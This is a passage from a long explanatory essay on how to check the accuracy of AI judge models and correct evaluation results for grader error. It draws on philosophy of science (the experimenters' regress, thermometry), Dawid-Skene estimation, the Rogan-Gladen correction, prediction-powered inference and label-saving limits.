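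Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers have mostly validated judge models by comparing their scores with human ratings. Early studies showed that the two correlated, which social scientists call convergent validity. Correlation with an established measure of the same thing supports a new measure only if the established measure is valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-written text, which found vague instructions and criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all.

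Their main example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 on how well written and grammatical its sentences were. Researchers who later tested judge models on SummEval changed the task. One paper used a scale from 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice to the definition of fluency. Another used a prompt that defined one star as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third had the judge either pick the more fluent of two summaries or give a mark out of ten, without defining fluency.

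If a judge with different instructions still correlates with the original ratings, the judge and the raters may share only something broad, such as a preference for summaries that are good overall. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judge models confuse fluency with relevance. A high correlation with fluency ratings is therefore weak evidence that the judge measures fluency. They also cite research showing that very uncertain human labels can make the correlation look artificially high.

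This position paper is based on commonly cited work, so it doesn't establish how often human labels are bad. Agreement with unexamined labels is still some evidence that a judge is accurate if the labellers probably do better than chance and the judge is unlikely to share their mistakes. But the evaluator needs a reason other than the agreement figure to believe both of these things.

### A grader's own track record

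A judge's record can't show that it is reliable if the record is built only from its own verdicts. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented an example of this problem in 2000. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, tells the story over ten days. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter full, and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she has a list of ten readings that she counts as correct, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

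Each step looks harmless, but Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* explains why with the old principle that an investigation can't support a conclusion it could not have undermined. Roxanne knows before she starts that she will record a match every day, whatever the gauge reads. If she put a dipstick in the tank, she might find a mismatch, so a match would be some evidence that the gauge is accurate.

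Evaluators can make Roxanne's mistake without noticing. Suppose an evaluator has a judge label 1,000 replies and stores those labels as the reference. A month later, she has the judge label the same replies again and finds that it agrees with the reference on 97% of them. She has learned how consistent the judge is, but nothing about its accuracy. Asking the judge how confident it is would be no better. Barnett compares this kind of check to visiting an island of truth-tellers and liars and asking a stranger whether he tells the truth.

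Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett thinks she should not have believed an unchecked gauge, which is close to Wright's position on prior justification. Others accept that she may believe the tank is full but deny that such beliefs can together support the gauge's reliability. They must then explain which step in her reasoning fails. Barnett argues that this is difficult because if the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, the reading is obviously correct. The dispute matters little to the evaluator because both sides agree that the ten-day record is worthless as a test.

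Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that one language model's approval of another is circular no matter how good the models are. Their proof assumes a system that treats every output as an observation, regardless of what produced it. An evaluator doesn't have to do this. If somebody has measured a second model's error rates on similar material, the evaluator can use that model as an imperfect measuring instrument.

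### Gravity waves and the experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that physicists face a similar circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. As Franklin (1999) summarises it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

Collins's main case concerns gravity waves, faint disturbances that Einstein's theory predicts. The physicist Joseph Weber hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and measured its vibrations. In 1969 he claimed to detect about seven peaks a day. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* quotes Collins's account of the problem. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were reaching the Earth, but they could recognise a good detector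 only by whether it gave the right result, which they did not yet know.

Collins concluded that scientists escape the circle by negotiation, in which careers and interests play a part. When he asked physicists why they believed some experiments and not others, their reasons included the experimenter's personality, the prestige of his university and his nationality. Feiten points out that this doesn't show the physicists lacked better reasons, because people can have scientific grounds for a view and mention others too.

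Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the better reasons existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, which Franklin co-wrote, sets them out. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They also calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. Their detectors registered the pulses, but Weber's method missed them. Weber also admitted a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors.

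Collins replies that the calibration pulse, applied at one end of the bar, is a substitute for a gravity wave, which would act on the whole bar at once. The test is informative only if the detector responds to both in nearly the same way. On his Cardiff University page, he argues that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test for this reason.

Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber. Anyone who rejected the test pulses would still have to explain the programming error and the six failures. But Collins is right that calibration rests on an assumption of its own, which is least secure when nobody has seen the real signal. He also accepts that the circle is sometimes easy to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes him on a type of laser that was difficult to build but could vaporise concrete when it worked, so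 nobody had to negotiate over whether a particular laser worked.

*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) treats the dispute as both social and evidential. On this account, the experiments alone may not have settled the dispute, but physicists also had legitimate grounds for deciding whom to trust. Evaluators can use such grounds too. For example, a labelling team that has published and corrected its mistakes deserves more trust than one with no public record.

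### Planted items

An evaluator can check a grader without using another grader by planting items whose right verdict she already knows. For example, she might take a correct answer, introduce an error, and see whether the grader fails it. She knows it should fail because she added the error herself.

This works only if the item is what she thinks it is. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case where it was not. Language models wrote a true and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, and judge models had to pick the true one. One judge, GLM, was right about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on a similar English set. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500, and replacing the model that wrote the answers seemed to explain it.

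The gap came from an error in Ballı's software, which limited both the judges and one of the two models that wrote the answers to five tokens (words or parts of words). This was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but cut off that model's false answers after a few words, so GLM had been choosing between an answer and a fragment. None of the statistical checks revealed the error, because they all used the judges' verdicts and not the items themselves. Ballı found it by reading the answers, and the gap disappeared after he corrected the limit.

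He then built 50 items mechanically, by changing the first number in a sentence, but deliberately left 20 of them unchanged to imitate the fault. A program that compared each sentence with its original caught all 20. He recommends making changes mechanically where possible, and otherwise reading 15 to 20 raw items from each source before calculating anything.

Even the mechanical check requires an assumption, because it confirms that a sentence has changed but not that it is now false. If ten people attended a meeting, changing "at least 10 people attended" to "at least 9 people attended" leaves the sentence true. Collins's objection to test pulses also applies to all planted items, because a judge may catch a wrong number but miss the subtler errors that models make on their own.

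### Later outcomes and formal proofs

Sometimes the evaluator can check a grader by waiting to see what happens. If a judge model passes a software repair, the evaluator can see whether the repaired program keeps running, much as one can see whether the laser in Collins's example vaporises concrete.

However, outcomes often exist for only some of the verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 repairs, the project adopts those 60, and six of them cause faults within a year. The evaluator learns that at least 10% of the passes were wrong. Nobody used the 40 rejected repairs, so she learns nothing about them and can't calculate the judge's sensitivity or specificity. She also has to assume that users noticed the faults and traced them to the right repair. For a chatbot's medical advice, this assumption is usually false, since a developer rarely finds out what happened to the person who asked.

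Formal proof is stronger where it is available. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. This check doesn't depend on the writer's competence or on whether anyone found the argument convincing. An evaluator who trusts the kernel can therefore accept even a very long proof from a model she doesn't trust.

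Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. A model could therefore prove a statement that looks like the one a mathematician had in mind but means something else. Checking for this requires reading the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Engineers who prove that a program meets its specification also depend on the specification, which can be too lax, just as a software test can.

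### Estimating accuracy from agreement

No proof can settle whether a reply is harmful, and its effects may never come to light. The evaluator may have nothing to work with except several fallible graders. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each grader's error rates in this situation without any reference labels. It works as follows for pass or fail verdicts:

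1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to calculate each grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of outputs that deserve a pass.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output deserves a pass, giving more weight to the more accurate graders.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and continue until the figures stop changing.

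Step 3 uses Bayes's theorem. Suppose half of the outputs deserve a pass, grader A is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs, and graders B and C are right 70% of the time. A passes an output that B and C fail. If the output deserves a pass, the chance of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it deserves a fail, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The probability that it deserves a pass is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%, so A's verdict outweighs the other two.

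It may seem impossible to learn who is accurate merely from who agrees with whom. The trick is that accurate graders agree with others more often. If the three make their mistakes independently, A agrees with B when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A also agrees with C 66% of the time, while B and C agree 58% of the time. Let a grader's edge, e, be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect grader has an edge of 1. Then for any two graders:

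2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

The three agreement rates give 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The square of A's edge is therefore 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8. The evaluator can then calculate A's accuracy, correctly, as 90% without seeing any of the correct answers.

She still has to assume that the three graders are not all usually wrong, because an edge of −0.8 has the same square as 0.8 and would fit the data equally well. She also assumes that each output has one right verdict, which may be false for the fasting reply. Her most doubtful assumption is that the graders' mistakes are independent.

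Suppose B and C are copies of the same model, so they always agree, and each still agrees with A 66% of the time. A is actually right 90% of the time, and B and C are right 70% of the time. The same calculation now gives A an accuracy of 66% and B and C an accuracy of 100%, because it counts the errors B and C share as correct answers.

With only three graders, this problem can't be detected from the verdicts. The full model has seven unknown rates (two for each grader, plus the share of outputs that deserve a pass). The eight possible combinations of verdicts provide only seven independent proportions, so estimating the rates leaves none to test the assumption. Adding graders makes it possible to detect some shared errors, but not errors that every grader makes.

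### Panels that make the same mistakes

Shared errors also limit a simple majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If the three are identical, it is right 80% of the time. A more realistic panel lies between these extremes. In the third column of the table below, every judge is again right 80% of the time, but all of them get the same 10% of outputs wrong and err independently on the rest:

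| Judges | Independent errors | All wrong on the same 10% | Identical judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80% |

The third column can never exceed 90%, however many judges the evaluator adds. A panel of nine will be unanimously wrong on every output in the shared 10%, so the evaluator can't assume that a unanimous verdict is correct.

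Language models do share many errors, as the MMStar results suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore improve each judge but make the panel's errors less independent.

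One way to check a grader is to compare its results with those of different kinds of grader. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through several kinds of microscope, including optical and electron microscopes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these instruments have different sources of error, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. Three language models that learned from much the same text may share errors, like three optical microscopes with lenses from one factory. A language model, a software test and a human expert would make a better panel because they are likely to fail for different reasons.

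### What disagreement proves

Disagreement between graders supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two judges who disagree about which tasks a model completed correctly cannot both be entirely right. Suppose two judges give pass or fail verdicts on 100 outputs and differ on 30. One of them is wrong on each of those 30, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, and at least one judge has made 15 or more. If the evaluator required both to be 90% accurate, she knows that at least one has failed.

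This argument assumes only that each output has one right verdict. It holds without labels and even if the judges' errors aren't independent. If competent people could defend either verdict on some of the 30, the alarm may be due to a vague question rather than a bad judge.

An alarm of this kind can't identify which judge is faulty. It also can't detect mistakes that both judges make, so the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that they are right. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges both limits and suggests treating a doubtful answer key as another grader that may be the faulty one.

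The general principle still holds, but his worked example doesn't demonstrate it. Two graders each decided whether answer A was better, answer B was better, or the two were tied, in 25 comparisons. He concludes from their verdicts that at least one grader must have been less than 50% accurate on some type of comparison. But suppose A was really better in 5 comparisons, B was better in 15, and 5 were ties. The published counts are consistent with one grader being right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the other on 3, 15 and 3. Both would then be more than 50% accurate on every type, so the alarm should not have sounded.

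### How thermometers improved

All these checks rely on something the evaluator has not checked. The first people to build thermometers were in a similar position, because they had no thermometer to check theirs against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, shows in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists still made progress.

People first judged temperature by touch. Early instruments, called thermoscopes, showed whether something was getting hotter or colder but had no numbers. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with what the hand could feel. Later, people used them to correct the hand. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading in both places, and people accepted that reading over what their hands felt.

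A numerical scale was harder to establish, because thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and still disagree in between. Finding out which fluid expands evenly with temperature would require already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air.

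In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, scientists adopt the best standard they have, even though it is imperfect, and use it to build a better one. They then use the new standard to correct the old one. Their starting point can be open to doubt as long as they keep revising.

People wrote MMLU's answer key, and developers used it to measure their models. Once the models were good enough, Yue and Vance found 63 wrong answers in the key by checking questions where the models unanimously disagreed with it. The disagreement only identified which answers to check. For instance, the definition of GDP settles the question about the imported entertainment system, regardless of how the models voted.

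Regnault's test also applies to graders, though it can only rule them out. The judge in Zhang's experiment would fail, since its verdicts on some models depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. But the two judges that Norman and colleagues found to be consistent but strongly biased by position would pass if the evaluator only repeated the same comparisons. Regnault varied the glass and the density of the air in his thermometers, and an evaluator would similarly have to vary the order of the answers, the wording of the instructions and the type of grader.

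The comparison with thermometry is weakest in two places. First, developers train language models on human writing and human ratings, so a model judge may agree with people because it has learned their mistakes. A thermoscope's agreement with touch was informative partly because nobody had trained the thermoscope on people's sensations. Second, thermometry converged on a single quantity, which physicists could relate to other quantities, such as pressure, by well-tested laws. Mathematics and programming allow similar checks, because people can use proofs, tests and running programs to correct one another. For the fasting reply, better medical evidence could correct a dietitian who is wrong about insulin, but there may be no single degree of harmfulness for successive panels to converge on.

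## Can a result be corrected for known grader errors?

An evaluator who has measured how often her judge model errs can use the share of outputs it passed to estimate the share that should have passed. Rogan and Gladen published the calculation in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and work out how uncertain the corrected estimate is.

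### Working back from the observed rate

Let t be the true rate, meaning the share of outputs that deserve a pass, and let s and c be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge's passes come from two groups. It passes a share s of the deserving outputs, and it wrongly passes a share 1 − c of the others. The rate the evaluator observes, p, is therefore:

p = s·t + (1 − c)(1 − t)

Multiplying this out gives p = (s + c − 1)t + (1 − c). Solving for t gives the correction:

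t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and 60% of a model's outputs deserve a pass. The judge passes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65% of them. The evaluator sees only the 65%, but the formula recovers the true pass rate, (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

When 80% of a model's outputs are good, this judge passes as many bad outputs as it fails good ones, so its errors cancel. It overrates models below that rate and underrates models above it.

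The formula also applies to the company that claimed a harmful rate of at most 2%, with "harmful" in place of "pass". If the 15 marks in 100 came from the lenient judge, which catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%. If they came from the strict judge, the result is about −7%, which is impossible. The strict judge should mark about 20 answers in 100 even if none is harmful, so either the count is low by chance or the judge wrongly marks fewer of these answers than its measured error rate predicts. Lee and colleagues replace such negative results with zero.

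### Why a poor judge gives an uncertain correction

The observed rate rises by s + c − 1 points for each point that the true rate rises. That is 0.21 points for a judge with a sensitivity (s) of 96% and a specificity (c) of 25%, much like the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback for student programs. If two models have true rates of 40% and 60%, this judge passes 83.4% and 87.6% of their outputs, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to about 4. Dividing the observed gap by 0.21 restores the true gap, but it also multiplies every chance error in the observed rates by nearly five. If s + c equals 1, the judge passes the same share of outputs from every model, and no calculation can recover the true rates.

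The evaluator usually has to estimate s and c as well, from outputs that people have labelled. If the judge grades n outputs, and people have labelled m₁ deserving outputs and m₀ undeserving ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + t²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

The three terms on top come from the limited number of graded outputs, the uncertainty about specificity and the uncertainty about sensitivity. The table applies the formula to a model with a true rate of 60%, when the judge grades 1,000 outputs and people have labelled 100 outputs of each kind:

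| | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 80% | Sensitivity 96%, specificity 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 65.0% | 87.6% |
| 95% margin if one ignores the judge's errors | ±3.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| Corrected rate | 60% | 60% |
| 95% margin after correction | ±6.7 points | ±21.8 points |

Without correction, the worse judge has the smaller margin of error, although its score is almost 28 points too high. Having it grade more outputs barely narrows the corrected margin, which would still be about ±20 points with unlimited verdicts because the judge's error rates would remain uncertain.

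Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 points wide.

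### What a sample balanced by verdict can estimate

An evaluator can't pick out 100 undeserving outputs before anyone has labelled them, but she can pick outputs by the judge's verdict. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, did this for a benchmark in which AI agents answer long series of questions about a dataset. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares each answer with a reference answer. Three people reviewed 450 answers between them without seeing the judge's verdicts:

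| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge: fail | 9 | 212 | 221 |

Xu and colleagues describe the sample as 225 answers with each verdict, but the published counts add up to 229 and 221. The rows give the error rate for each verdict, so 9.6% of the passes and 4.1% of the fails were wrong.

The column percentages don't reliably give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because they depend on the auditors' choice to sample about as many of the judge's passes as its fails. In this sample, sensitivity is 207 of 216, or 96%, and specificity is 212 of 234, or 91%. Suppose the judge passed only 20% of the answers from which the sample came. Of 1,000 answers, it would pass 200, about 19 of them wrongly, and fail 800, about 33 wrongly. Its sensitivity would then be 181 of 213, or 85%, and its specificity 767 of 787, or 98%.

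The evaluator can get the true rate directly by weighting each row properly. Of the 1,000 answers, about 181 are correct passes and 33 are correct answers that the judge failed, so 21.3% are correct. If she instead put the 96% and 91% into the correction formula, she would get 12.3%, which is much further from the true rate than the raw score of 20%.

The weighted figure is still rough, because the sample also contains equal numbers of answers from each of five models and six subject areas. Sports has three of the benchmark's 68 tasks and geoscience has 19, yet each supplied 75 answers. A proper estimate would also weight by subject area.

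The error rate among a judge's passes or fails also can't be carried over from one model to another. When the judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity grades a model with a true pass rate of 60%, about 88% of its passes are correct. When the same judge grades a model with a true pass rate of 20%, only about 54% of its passes are correct. Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same across the two models, so they are more useful to an evaluator who wants to reuse old labels.

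### When the judge's errors differ between models

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and they add up to more than 100%, it shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order. If they differ, it can reverse the order. Suppose model B's wrong answers are more persuasive than model A's, so the judge catches fewer of them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 55% |
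| Judge's sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Observed rate | 61% | 66% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 60% | 55% |
| Corrected with an average specificity of 80% | 55% | 61% |

The last row shows that a correction can increase the error. If an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on a mixture of both models' outputs and then applies the average, model B's false lead grows from about 5 points to about 6.

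A judge can even reverse a whole ranking, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. For example, an evaluator might grade two models on 100 true-or-false questions, using a judge model's answers as the key. The judge is right on 80 questions. One model is right on the same 80 and five others, and a better model is right on the same 80 and ten others. When the judge and a model are both wrong on a true-or-false question, they give the same answer, which counts as correct. The first model therefore scores 95% and the better model 90%. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models of mid-2024 on MMLU against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions. The ranking changed a great deal.

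A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the labels on 90% of each model's outputs, its score for a model may be up to 10 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can therefore trust the order of two models only if their scores are more than 20 points apart.

Statistical tests on raw verdicts don't help either. If models A and B both had a true rate of 60%, the judge in the table would still pass 61% of A's outputs and 69% of B's. With 1,000 outputs from each, an ordinary significance test would put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at well under 1 in 1,000. The gap would come from the judge's errors rather than from chance. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run such tests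 on raw judge scores. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly, by many measures of agreement. This is probably because even a small bias is easy to detect when the judge makes little random error, and the bias then appears in the test as a difference between the models.

Correction improves rankings only if there are enough labels. Lee and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena data at random 100 times and checked how often each method put the six models in the order that human votes gave:

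| Judge and share of data used to measure its errors | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave nearly the right order, and correcting them with few labels added more noise than it removed bias.

### Prediction-powered inference

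Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator can estimate the judge's average error on the outputs she is grading. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. For pass or fail verdicts on one model's outputs, it works as follows:

1. The judge grades a large number of outputs, say 10,000, and passes 65%.
2. The evaluator draws another 200 outputs at random from the same source. People label them and the judge grades them too.
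3. For each of the 200, she counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and subtracts the judge's verdict from the human label. The result is 1 for a wrong fail, −1 for a wrong pass and 0 if the two agree.
4. She averages the results. With 6 wrong fails and 16 wrong passes, the average is (6 − 16) / 200, or −5 percentage points.
5. She adds this to the judge's pass rate, which gives 65% − 5%, or 60%.

The variance of this estimate is the variance of the verdicts divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the differences in step 3 divided by 200. The first part is tiny because there are so many verdicts. The second is small if the judge and the labellers usually agree. In this example the 95% margin is ±4.6 points, compared with ±6.8 for the 200 labels alone. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 430 labels to match that margin.

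A bad judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. With the judge that has 25% specificity, the margin of error would be ±6.9 points. Later versions of the method therefore take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the average of the human labels, and give the judge less weight if its verdicts are only weakly correlated with the labels. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the labels alone, but this judge would add only as much information as about 20 extra labels.

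The evaluator also has to estimate the best weight, and that estimate is unreliable with few labels. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels. Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For a model with a true rate of 60%, the squared correlation is 0.59 for the judge with 80% specificity and 0.10 for the one with 25%.

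Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for each model. Suppose the evaluator reuses the correction of −5 points for a new model with a true rate of 20%. The judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 35% of the new model's outputs, so the evaluator would report 30%. The formula with sensitivity and specificity would give 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because evaluators often collect labels once and keep using them. But the formula gives the right answer only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new model's outputs as on the old ones. Fresh random labels remove the need for that assumption and are the better choice when the evaluator can collect them.

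### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a judge model can't replace most of the human labelling needed to evaluate the strongest models. Suppose the judge agrees with the reference labels on at least 50% of outputs, but its agreement rate is no higher than the graded model's true rate of correct outputs. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most half, however many outputs it grades.

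Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased method can increase the effective number of labels by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if a is no higher than b, which limits the factor to 2.

For example, if a model fails 10 tasks in 100 and the judge agrees with the labels on 90, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find. A judge that passes 95% of good outputs and fails 45% of wrong ones would have this level of agreement. An evaluator using it would still need about 820 labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels alone. If all the judge's mistakes were good outputs that it failed, she would need about 560. A program that passes 90% of outputs at random would not reduce the number of labels needed, because its verdicts would contain no information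 about which outputs are good, even though it would agree with the labels 82% of the time and give the right average score.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Labels and verdicts are both pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that return probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average.
- The evaluator chooses the outputs to label at random.
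- The judge is no more accurate at grading than the model is at the task.

The last condition matters most in practice. It plausibly holds when an evaluator uses last year's model to grade a new one on questions that are hard for both. It often fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as when a judge only has to check whether a short answer contains a stated claim. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. The factor-of-2 limit also doesn't apply to weak models, because a strong judge can easily be right more often than they are.

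Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which judges from 2023 and 2024 could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed to evaluate models from the same years. With pass or fail verdicts on MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, the factor was slightly below 2. The judges are now old, but the proof does not depend on any particular model, so a newer judge can push the factor above 2 only if it is more accurate than the model it grades.

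The correction formula with sensitivity and specificity can save even less labelling, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge, not the model. Lee and colleagues calculate when it is more precise than using the same number of labels to measure the model directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the formula is more precise only for models with true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

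Evaluators may need somewhat fewer human labels if they don't choose the items to label at random. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. It draws 20 possible samples, and people label the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its level on the full set. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. But the estimate may be biased, and the method works only if a sample that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

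### What every correction takes for granted

Each of these methods treats the reference labels as correct. Suppose the labellers pass every good output but also pass 10% of the bad ones. If 60% of a model's outputs are good, the labellers will pass 64%, and prediction-powered inference will converge on 64% rather than 60% as the evaluator collects more labels.

Lee and colleagues also assume that the labellers agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements, such as how many dietitians on a panel must object. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a method that needs no reference labels, but still recommends using them when researchers can collect them.

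The labelled outputs must also be a random sample, or one whose selection bias the evaluator can correct by weighting. If people check only the outputs that the judge marked as failures, their corrections will raise the pass rate in the first example from 65% to 68%, although the true rate is 60%.

Finally, the judge must make errors at the same rate on the labelled outputs as on the rest. Randomly choosing the outputs to label from a single batch meets this condition, provided that the judge and its instructions stay the same throughout. Reusing old error rates is riskier. Suppose a new model also has a true rate of 60%, but its mistakes are subtler, so the judge's specificity falls from 80% to 60%. The judge will pass 73% of its outputs, and the formula will give 71% if it uses the old specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by measuring error rates separately for different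 kinds of output, such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also describes a method that allows for such differences. Neither approach helps with a kind of output that nobody has labelled, and the margin of error does not reflect this problem because it covers only chance variation in the samples.

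## What happens to a conclusion when its grader fails?

Statistical correction needs labelled outputs, and evaluators often discover a fault before they have any. For example, someone might find that a benchmark's tests are broken after people have published scores and used them to rank models and make decisions. Only some of the conclusions drawn from those scores will still hold.

### Lost support and contrary evidence

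The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a vase looks red to you. If its owner tells you that it is white, you have a reason to believe that it is not red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the vase, you have what he called an undercutting defeater. The vase would look red under that lamp whether it was white or red, so its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red, but you have gained no reason to think it is any other colour.

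Discovering that a test is broken usually works like the red lamp. In the pylint task described earlier, the test file won't load unless the repair contains a function whose name the task description doesn't give. Once engineers find this fault, a model's fail no longer counts as evidence that it can't make such repairs. The fail doesn't become a pass, though, because a useless repair would have failed too. In the earlier calculation, an evaluator who learns that the test is broken returns to her original confidence of 0.90 that the model can do the task, and has no reason to go higher.

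When a grader fails, an engineer needs new evidence to learn whether the work it graded was correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports on a SWE-Bench Pro task from the OpenLibrary project whose description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. The engineer could correct that test and run it on a stored repair. The repair might then pass, or it might fail because of a real bug that the faulty test had hidden.

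A fault in a grader often undermines only its passes or only its fails. If a test is too strict, its fails are no longer good evidence, but its passes still are unless the model remembered the hidden requirement. If a test is too lax, only its fails remain good evidence.

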